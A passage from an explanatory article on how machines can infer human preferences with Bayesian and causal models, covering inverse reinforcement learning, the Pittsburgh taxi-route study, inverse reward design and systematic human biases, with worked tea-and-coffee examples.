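# Causal and Bayesian models of human preferences in value alignment

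## How probability and causation are used to model what people want

Value alignment is the problem of building machines that pursue what people want. In one line of research, the machine treats a person's preferences as unknown and infers them from the person's behaviour, much as a physician infers a disease from its symptoms. This research uses probability theory to determine how much a piece of behaviour should change the machine's estimate of those preferences, and the theory of causation to model what produced the behaviour and what would have changed it.

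### Why machines infer objectives

The obvious alternative is for people to define the objective and leave the rest to the machine, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model of AI. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It works less well for household tasks, where the stated objective can omit things people care about. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, imagines a household robot ordered to cook a high-protein dinner in a house with no meat. The robot cooks the family's cat because nobody told it that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. King Midas had the same problem when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and relatives did too.

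Russell thinks there is very little chance of writing down human objectives completely and correctly for a machine operating in the real world, and that omissions become more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. He told Conn that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want". On this view, choices, inaction, commands and permissions are evidence too. Under the three principles Russell sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also covers evidence people give unintentionally. Pushing a robot away reveals something about what a person wants, and so does a row of shoes lined up neatly at the front door, because somebody made the effort to arrange them.

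A machine that copies people's behaviour without modelling their preferences works only until circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that economists cannot predict the effect of a lower one from past behaviour alone. They therefore used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what the owners want, and computed from those preferences what they would do under tax rates Denmark had never tried. A machine that must act for someone in a new situation faces the same task.

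### Rewards, policies and choices

Researchers usually model preferences with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the person. This is a simplification, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discussed below, disputes that human motivation can be reduced to anything like a reward function.

Most of what people do unfolds over time, so the standard setting is a sequential decision problem. It has states (the kettle is cold, the kettle is hot), actions (switch it on, wait) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that says which action the person takes in each state, or takes with what probability. The value of a policy is the total reward it can be expected to bring, discounted:

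V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here r is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. Ordinary planning takes r as given and finds the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this by using observed behaviour to find a reward function that would explain it.

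Bayes' rule supplies the inference. The machine begins with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward function before it has seen any behaviour. It also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each possible action for a person who has a given reward function. When the machine observes a choice c, it computes a posterior, its revised probability for each candidate:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

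In words, the posterior is proportional to the choice model times the prior. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Nearly everything contentious sits in the choice model. If the machine assumed that people always take the best option, then one choice would eliminate every reward function under which something else was better, and one slip of the hand could eliminate the truth. The usual remedy is to assume that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. A noisily rational person chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

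P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ that the person had. β is the degree of rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With only two options, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference between the two rewards. This special case is known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model.

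Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by assuming only that the person does nearly as well as possible on average, within some fixed margin. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the exponential one is the most random, so it adds the least information beyond that assumption. Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption, in an argument that Rawat and Rust retrace. They assume that the person always takes the option that is best at that moment, but that the worth of each option includes a private component, such as a passing mood, which the observer cannot see. If these private components follow the "extreme value" distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly as if they came from the exponential formula.

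The same β can describe a person who makes mistakes or a person who makes none but has hidden reasons. The equations do not distinguish the two, but a helper should, because it should correct an odd choice that is a mistake and respect one made for hidden reasons.

### Tea, coffee and a broken machine

Suppose that a machine considers two hypotheses about someone, "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee", and starts with even odds. The preferred drink is worth 1, the other 0, and β = 2. A person who prefers tea then makes tea with probability e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88, and a person who prefers coffee makes tea with probability 0.12. One morning the person makes tea. The posterior for "prefers tea" is

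0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

If the person makes tea again the next day, the same calculation, with 0.88 as the new prior, gives about 0.98. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds of "prefers tea" by e², about 7.4, and each cup of coffee divides them by the same amount, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

These figures depend heavily on β. With β = 0.5, two cups of tea raise the probability only to 0.73, and with β = 0 no amount of tea changes it. A machine that assumes β = 2 for someone whose β is actually 0.5 will be much more confident than two cups of tea justify.

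Now suppose that the coffee machine was broken that morning. Tea was the only option, so a tea lover and a coffee lover would each have made tea with probability 1. The two numbers cancel in Bayes' rule and the posterior stays at 0.5, so the tea is no evidence of which drink the person prefers. The result changes because the denominator of the choice formula sums over the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues call these options the choice set and warn that the machine seldom sees it. When someone demonstrates a task, the machine observes what they did and has to guess what else they could have done.

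Babies may be drawing the same distinction. Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, review experiments in which infants watched an agent go repeatedly to one of two objects. The infants looked longer when the agent later went to the other object, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Other infants first saw the agent go to the same object when it was the only one in view, and they looked about equally long whichever object the agent approached afterwards. *The Development of Infants’ Use of Novel Verbal Information* gives the natural explanation, that an agent might reach for an object simply because there is no other. But according to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants may instead not see a reach for a lone object as having a goal, or may not register which object it was.

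### Causal diagrams, seeing and doing

What the machine needs to know about the kitchen fits in a causal diagram. A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. This one is

preference → drink ← state of the coffee machine

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow runs from X to Y if changing X from outside can change Y while the other variables are held at some fixed setting. Here the drink has two causes, the preference and the coffee machine, so inferring the preference from the drink requires accounting for the machine.

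A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training scheme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so a simple comparison of trainees with everyone else makes the scheme look more effective than it is.

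The kitchen can also have a confounder. Suppose one fuse feeds both the coffee machine and the radio, and it blows on one morning in five. The person prefers coffee, with β = 2 as before. When the fuse has blown, the radio is silent and the person makes tea. On all other mornings the radio plays, and the person makes tea only 12 per cent of the time. A machine that keeps a tally will find tea on every silent morning, and may conclude that silence makes this person prefer tea. But if the machine switches the radio off every day, the coffee machine still works four mornings in five, and the person makes tea at a rate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 30 per cent, the same rate as before the intervention.

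The standard notation separates the two quantities. P(tea | radio silent), which is 1, is the probability of tea given that one *observes* silence. P(tea | do(radio silent)), about 0.30, is the probability of tea when someone *intervenes* to silence the radio. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates the distinction with aspirin. How often a person takes one when they have a headache is a question about seeing, and whether taking one now will cure the headache is a question about doing. In the diagram, an intervention on a variable erases the arrows that point into it and leaves the others in place. A randomised drug trial does this by using a coin toss to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it. A machine learning about drink preferences can intervene by mending the coffee machine.

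A third sort of question involves counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened on an occasion when something else did, such as "She would have made coffee if the machine had worked." Wang and colleagues use a bet to show how counterfactuals differ from claims about interventions. A player who calls a coin toss correctly wins 10,000 dollars. The player calls heads and loses. Calling heads is no worse than calling tails as a general policy, but on this toss calling tails would have won 10,000 dollars. Counterfactuals usually need stronger assumptions than claims about interventions, often ones that no data can test. This is awkward for modeling preferences, because a preference is largely a claim about choices that the person did not get to make.

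Researchers now apply these methods to language models, which companies train partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and the two answers as the intervention and the person's verdict as the outcome. They point to one likely confounder, the expertise of the person who both writes the prompt and judges the answers. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) frames the problem similarly and recommends causal methods for this step of training in particular.

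### How the inference can fail

A machine with too little data is merely uncertain about what a person prefers. After seeing the person choose tea once, it still assigns a 12 per cent probability to "prefers coffee". Observing more mornings when both drinks are available will resolve the uncertainty.

Observing more mornings does not always reveal a preference. A preference is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the assumptions made, would determine it. If the coffee machine never works, the posterior stays at 0.5 even after a thousand cups of tea. Even when everything in the kitchen works, choices do not fully determine β or the values of tea and coffee. A person for whom tea is worth 1, coffee is worth 0 and β is 2 will behave exactly like someone for whom tea is worth 2, coffee is worth 0 and β is 1, and also like someone for whom tea is worth 11, coffee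 is worth 10 and β is 2.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding 10 to the value of everything changes no decision, but in sequential problems it can do damage. Rawat and Rust explain that even when the machine knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, a reward function has a separate unknown for every pairing of a state with an action, and the policy provides fewer independent numbers than that. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknowns but only 20 numbers to determine them. This leaves room to add a bonus for entering each state and subtract it on leaving, with the right discounting. The reward function changes but behaviour doesn't, because the additions and subtractions cancel along every route. That cancelling depends on the transition probabilities of the old environment, so two reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well can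 favour different actions in a new environment, where the machine is meant to use them.

The solution is a different kind of data. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two environments identifies its rewards up to a constant, if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough. Fixing the coffee machine applies the same idea on a small scale.

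Misspecification is a worse problem, because the learning machine can become confident in a wrong answer, leaving no uncertainty to warn anyone. A model is misspecified if its assumptions rule out the truth. Suppose the coffee machine is broken again, but the learning machine's model assumes it works. Each cup of tea still multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by 7.4, and after a week the odds exceed a million to one. If the person actually prefers coffee and is drinking tea only until the coffee machine is repaired, more data makes the error worse.

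The model's assumptions about the person's competence may also be wrong. Russell notes that a machine that assumes perfect rationality might well conclude that someone who lost a game of chess preferred to lose. A finite β reduces this problem by allowing for mistakes. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise cannot explain all the ways people fail to make the best choice, and recommends richer models of human limitations.

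Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the broken-coffee-machine error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A machine that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The researchers then simulated such errors on grids containing lava. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a goal square, and the best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Its estimate of the rewards was badly wrong, and its plan scored 0.666 lower on the true reward than the plan of a robot that knew the person's real options.

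A robot with a wrong list of a person's options does not always do harm. When Freedman and colleagues generated the lists at random, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried. They also proved that certain errors cancel out on average, provided that the person would have made the same choice from either list. The worst results came when the best option was on the robot's list but not on the person's, and each list also had entries that the other lacked. In extreme cases, the robot ends up believing the opposite of the truth. The experiments used toy grids and simulated people, so they show that the harm can be large but not how common it is. The researchers add that an error is easy to detect when the person does something the robot had thought impossible. A coffee drinker who makes tea every morning because there is no coffee would not reveal the error this way, since the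 robot already counts tea as an option.

Russell calls machines "provably beneficial" if their benefit to people follows as a theorem from stated assumptions. Those assumptions include a prior, a model of how people choose, and some account of what else could have caused their behaviour, so the guarantee applies only where these models are right.

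## Inferring rewards from taxi routes and from written objectives

Driving across a city takes hundreds of choices, and most turns only put the driver in a better position for the next one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from sequences of choices like these. Russell posed the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Ramachandran and Amir repeat this definition in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The paper first characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

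Any observed behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone walking from A to B, who may like B or may dislike A.

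The bonuses that cancel along every route, described earlier, have a general form called potential-based shaping. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Whatever h is, r and r′ lead to the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out how far this can go. If people choose by the exponential formula with β = 1, one of the rewards that fit their behaviour perfectly is simply the logarithm of the probability with which they take each action.

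A commuter might take the bus on 80 per cent of mornings and walk on the rest. If each option's reward is the logarithm of its frequency, the bus gets −0.22 and walking gets −1.61, and the choice formula turns these rewards back into exactly 80 and 20 per cent. But this reward function only records a fondness for boarding the bus. If the company reroutes the bus to another town, a machine using this reward function will still predict that the commuter boards it 80 per cent of the time.

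Ng and Russell chose the candidate reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This suits a flawless demonstrator, but if a driver sometimes takes a poor route, there may be no sensible reward under which their policy beats every alternative.

### A probability for every reward function

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidate reward functions and giving each a probability. Their method, Bayesian IRL, uses a choice model to update a prior into a posterior, and adapts these steps to sequences of actions.

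The prior can encode what the builders know about the task. If they know nothing, it can treat every reward within some range as equally likely. If most states probably matter little, a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, is a better choice. For a task with a goal, the paper suggests a distribution that puts most rewards near the bottom of the range and a few near the top. For adventure games where a player hunts for treasure in a dungeon, it introduces a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since a locked door makes no difference once the player has picked up the treasure.

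The choice model needs more care, because the immediate reward of an action says little about why someone took it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use the action's value, written Q*(s, a): the reward now plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of that value:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

Here R is a candidate reward function and α plays the role of β. Suppose someone can stay in an armchair, which is worth 0, or get up, which has a reward of −0.1, and have tea one step later. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 2. If tea is worth 1 to this person, getting up has the value −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and they get up with probability 0.83. If tea is worth 0 to them, the value is −0.1 and the probability is 0.45. Seeing them get up, even before they have any tea, raises the probability that they like tea from 0.5 to 0.65.

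To combine many observations, the machine multiplies the probabilities of the separate actions. This is valid if, as Ramachandran and Amir assume, the person is trying to collect reward and their policy does not change over time. A tourist who wanders around to learn the streets violates both assumptions.

Computing the posterior is hard because a reward function for 1,000 states is a list of 1,000 numbers, and there are too many such lists to check them all. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among them. It starts from a random list and works out the best policy for it. It then considers a neighbouring list, with one number slightly changed, and checks whether the old policy is still the best. If it isn't, a few steps of repair usually suffice, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem again. If the new list is more probable, the walk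 always moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new list's probability divided by the old one's. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a uniform prior and suitably bounded rewards, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states.

A machine that has a posterior over rewards and can learn nothing more should act as if the true reward were the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Any fixed policy leads to an expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted, and these numbers do not depend on the rewards. The policy's value is the sum over states of visits times reward. Averaging that sum over the posterior gives visits times average reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has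 the highest expected value.

Averaging over possible reward functions can lead a machine to choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose a machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to a guest valuing tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and a 40 per cent probability to the reverse. Both kinds of guest value cocoa at 0.7. The average values are 0.6 for tea, 0.4 for coffee and 0.7 for cocoa, so the machine should serve cocoa. A machine that acted on the single most probable reward function would serve tea and do worse on average.

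The condition about learning nothing more matters because if the machine could ask the guest for a penalty of 0.1, asking would have an expected reward of 0.9 and would beat cocoa. Averaging also makes the ambiguity of scale harmful. If all the coffee lover's rewards are multiplied by ten, that guest's best choice stays the same, but the averages become 0.6 for tea, 4 for coffee and 3.22 for cocoa, so the machine now serves coffee. It has to get the relative scale of its candidates from the prior, or from how consistently the person chooses.

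Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated agent had not quite finished learning its task, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. However, the demonstrators were programs, and the experimenters knew their rewards because they had generated them.

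### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving and about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained their model on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments, each treated as a state in the model, and 900,000 possible moves between them.

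They described a route by 22 numbers, such as the miles driven on interstates and the count of hard left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the same weights apply whatever the destination. The probability of a route is then

P(route) ∝ exp(θ · f)

where f is the list of 22 numbers and θ the list of weights. To learn the weights, the program starts with a guess and computes how many miles of each road type the model predicts on average. If the drivers used interstates more than predicted, it raises the weight on interstates, and it repeats this until the predicted averages match the observed ones. Of all the distributions over routes that match those averages, the exponential one is again the most random. It has the greatest entropy, which gives the method its name.

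The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, whereas Bayesian IRL assigns them to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road that forks later. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at A and again at the fork, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The maximum-entropy model gives each a third. If drivers took all three routes equally often, inference with the action-based model would wrongly suggest that they disliked the road that doesn't fork.

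The test gave each model the start and end of a trip and compared its predicted route with the driver's.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

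The maximum-entropy model did best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant but modest. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicted 72 per cent of the distance, and the maximum-entropy model improved on the action-based model by about one percentage point. On nearly half the trips, it still predicted more than a tenth of the distance incorrectly.

Accurate predictions are also weaker evidence about preferences than they seem. The model's features left out traffic, weather and the time of day, which Ziebart and colleagues planned to add. A driver who leaves the interstate at rush hour to avoid a jam therefore looks like one who dislikes interstates, much as the broken coffee machine made a coffee drinker look like a tea drinker. To save computing time, the researchers also restricted the model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which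 required an assumption about the drivers' options.

The same probabilities can be used with Bayes' rule to infer how likely each possible destination is, given the first part of a trip. In one example with five destinations, a taxi heads west. This is a very inefficient way to start a trip to any of the three destinations in the east, so the other two get nearly all the probability.

### When the evidence is a written objective

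People who build robots usually write a reward function rather than demonstrate every task, and a robot built on the standard model maximises that function as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should instead treat the function as one more piece of evidence about what its designer wants.

In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Her reward function doesn't mention lava because she never thought of it. When the robot later encounters lava, the function, read literally, gives it no reason to go around.

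Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the written function a proxy, and they assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour *in the training environment*:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at the job. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this formula to get a posterior over true rewards.

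In a small version of Alice's problem, each step has a reward of −0.1. On the training map, the direct path to the target takes four steps, two of them on grass, and a detour over dirt takes eight. Alice could write a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot on the detour, or one that ignores grass, which sends it along the direct path. She writes the one that penalises grass. If the true reward for each square of grass is an additional −1, the detour is worth −0.8 and the direct path −2.4, and with β = 2 she would write this proxy with probability 0.96. If grass has no effect on the true reward, the direct path is worth −0.4 and the probability falls to 0.31. If the robot began with even odds between these two possibilities, its posterior probability that Alice's true reward penalises grass is 76 per cent.

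The same calculation for lava gives a different answer. The training map has no lava, so the robot touches none there under any proxy. Alice would therefore have been equally likely to write her proxy whether she hated lava, loved it or had no opinion. The posterior for lava's reward equals the prior, even though the proxy, read literally, assigns lava a reward of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise interprets Alice's proxy by considering what else she might have written, and why.

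A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still walk into it. Suppose it gives equal probability to three rewards for a square of lava: −1, 0 and +1. On a new map, the direct path takes four steps and crosses one such square, while a detour takes eight steps over dirt. The average reward for lava is 0, so with a reward of −0.1 per step, the expected total is −0.4 for the direct path and −0.8 for the detour. A robot that follows Ramachandran and Amir's theorem chooses the path with the higher expected total, so it crosses the lava.

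Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest reward under any of them is highest. The direct path's lowest reward is −1.4 and the detour's is −0.8, so the robot takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidate reward functions.

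The theorem about averages is still correct, so this caution needs a justification. The most likely one is that the prior is wrong. It treats unknown terrain, for convenience, as equally likely to be wonderful or terrible, but in a world that people have arranged to suit themselves, an unplanned encounter is more often bad. A robot whose prior reflected this would avoid lava while maximising the average. Worst-case planning achieves something similar without anyone having to write that prior down, but it makes the robot cautious about everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

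Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for rewards. Adding the same amount to every option's reward changes nothing for a robot that maximises the average, but it can change which option has the best worst case, because the amount may differ between candidate reward functions. If the builders describe one option by a row of zeros, that option scores zero under every candidate, and the robot will pick it unless another option beats it under all of them. The researchers tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each candidate's reward with what it would have given for typical behaviour in training. In practice, this means their robot falls back on whatever behaviour most resembles its training.

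*Inverse Reward Design* tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, measuring the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava as a distinct terrain. In another, it had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that maximised the proxy could head for lava because one sensor read it as the target. The robot using inverse reward design inferred that Alice's proxy would have worked equally well in training with its weights on either sensor, so it headed for a target on which both agreed.

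The harder versions removed the label for lava, leaving the robot with 50 raw measurements for each square. With inverse reward design, the robot still avoided lava when Alice's proxy was a simple function of those measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

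The Lavaland experiments left studies with human designers for later, and in the simplest tests the experimenters picked the proxy at random. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method also requires the proxy, the full list of proxies the designer could have written and the behaviour each would produce. The true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates. If the robot described terrain by its colour values and considered only weighted sums of red, green and blue, probably no candidate would come close to what Alice wants.

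One of the researchers' shortcuts for computing the posterior shows how similar this is to learning from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards, the larger β is.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

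Jeon and colleagues extended this idea in 2020 to almost everything a person might do around a robot. They call their account reward-rational choice. It treats each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options and adds a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores robot behaviour, and a sentence or a shove is not robot behaviour. With the grounding written as ψ, the formula is

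P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

The various kinds of evidence differ only in what goes into it.

| Evidence | The person's options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes shown | The route they picked |
| Demonstration | Every possible route | The route they demonstrated |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's route, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
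| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | The route so far, followed by standing still |
| Instruction | Everything they could have said | A random route among those that fit the words |
| Written objective | Every proxy they could have written | The behaviour that the proxy produces in training |

Jeon and colleagues use a small world with a rug, some dirt and a goal to compare how much different kinds of feedback reveal. A person who prefers a route around the rug to one across it reveals that the rug is best avoided. Since both routes end at the goal, this comparison doesn't reveal whether the goal is good. A demonstration of the route around the rug reveals that the goal is good too, because the person could have demonstrated a route that never reached it. A push that moves the robot off the rug is closer to the comparison, since every route the push could have produced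 ends at the goal.

This approach helps most with interpreting a person's decision to switch the robot off. That decision seems to carry very little information, and Jeon and colleagues found no earlier account of how to learn a reward function from it. In their formula, it means that the person prefers the robot to stop at that point rather than continue with its plan. The robot can then learn to avoid similar plans in future.

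The formula is general because it always assumes that people choose approximately what is best by their own standards from options the robot has listed correctly. It does not fit systematic errors, and it must be changed to fit demonstrations that a person chooses because the demonstrations are good for teaching.

### Economists' models and current methods

Economists had been working on the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. John Rust's early model, for example, concerned when to replace an engine. The person in such a model picks one action per period from a finite list and looks ahead. With the private, extreme-value components of worth described earlier, the value of being in a state is

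V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / σ)

where the sum runs over the available actions and σ is the size of the private components. With σ = 1, a state that offers two actions worth 1 each has the value 1.69. The extra 0.69 is there because the person will be able to take whichever action suits them better on the day. Bayesian IRL leaves it out and values the state at 1, as if its noisy demonstrator expected to choose without any noise from then on.

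According to Rawat and Rust's survey of August 2026, a version of the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010 is mathematically nearly identical to the economists' model, so each field can use the other's tools. Computer scientists have scaled up the approach. The survey describes a 2024 study that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million adjustable numbers, compared with 22 weights in the Pittsburgh model. Using those preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

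Economists have mostly contributed care about identification. They often use an anchor action, whose reward the researcher claims to know in every state. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction in which the anchor is giving up on the story, with a reward of zero. Fixing the anchor's reward in every state removes exactly the freedom that shaping allows, so the remaining rewards follow from behaviour. If the claimed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but gives the wrong rewards.

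Other assumptions can also reduce the ambiguity about which rewards explain the behavior. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that vary over time, where the ambiguity is worse, and look for the reward function that changes least often or needs the fewest features. A method from 2018 assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that actions have deterministic outcomes. Rawat and Rust report a test of this method on a simulated four-legged robot. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, the robot learned to crawl using the inferred reward function. A robot trained by a rival method, which doesn't learn a reward function that can be reused in new conditions, failed completely.

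The computation has become much easier once an anchor is in place. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the reward that looked useless for the commuter, the logarithm of the action probabilities. Estimating those probabilities is a classification task in which the model predicts the action from the state. Every other reward that fits the behaviour differs from this one only by shaping, so the remaining task is to find the shaping function that gives the anchor its known reward. This takes a series of regressions, which standard software can run. If walking and taking the bus lead to the same place, the commuter's rewards can be calculated by hand. Setting the reward for walking to 0 gives the bus a reward of −0.22 − (−1.61), or 1.39.

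The paper also proves that this last step is unnecessary for comparing two policies in the environment where the person was observed. The logarithm alone gives the correct difference in value, because shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. A machine still needs the anchor to predict what the person would want under changed conditions, such as a rerouted bus.

Better computation does not test whether people choose the way the maximum-entropy model assumes. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the model exactly under some reward function, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the assumption. If people choose differently, the method still returns a single, well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs.

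## Inferring preferences from people who make systematic mistakes

A noisily rational person makes mistakes at random, so the option they choose most often is still the one they value most. But many human mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes random mistakes may predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

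### The vegetarian café and the doughnut shop

In the researchers' main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is a poor route whichever food she preferred. If she wanted a doughnut, another branch of the shop was closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the meal, she should have kept going to the café.

Evans and colleagues explain the walk with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern psychologists have found in people and other animals. In the simplest form of the model, a hyperbolic discounter divides the value of an outcome by 1 plus its delay. Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 6 and the meal at 10, and the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five.

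| Steps walked | Score of the doughnut | Score of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| 1 | 6/3 = 2.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| 2 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| 3 (at the shop door) | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

She leaves home planning to eat the meal, but at the door she strongly prefers the doughnut. The discount factor γ used so far cannot produce this reversal. With γ = 0.9, the doughnut is worth 4.37 and the meal 5.90 when she leaves home, and at the door the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 8.10, so the meal is worth 35 per cent more both times.

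Alice is a "Naive" planner, who assumes that she will score the options at the door as she does at home. A "Sophisticated" planner knows that her scores will change. Suppose Beth is Sophisticated and values the meal at 11. She foresees that at the door the meal would score only 3.67 against the doughnut's 6. A detour around the shop adds one step, but the meal's score from home is then 11/7 = 1.57, which is still higher than the doughnut's 1.50, so she takes the detour.

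A machine observing Alice has to jointly infer what she values and how she discounts the future. Suppose she tells a housemate that she is going to the café and then eats a doughnut. The machine gives four hypotheses equal priors. It treats the plan and the doughnut as two noisily rational choices with β = 1, each based on the scores at the time of that choice.

| Hypothesis | Plans the meal | Eats the doughnut | Both | Posterior |
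|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal 10, doughnut 6, discounts hyperbolically | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 70% |
| Meal 6, doughnut 10, discounts hyperbolically | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 25% |
| Meal 10, doughnut 6, does not discount | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
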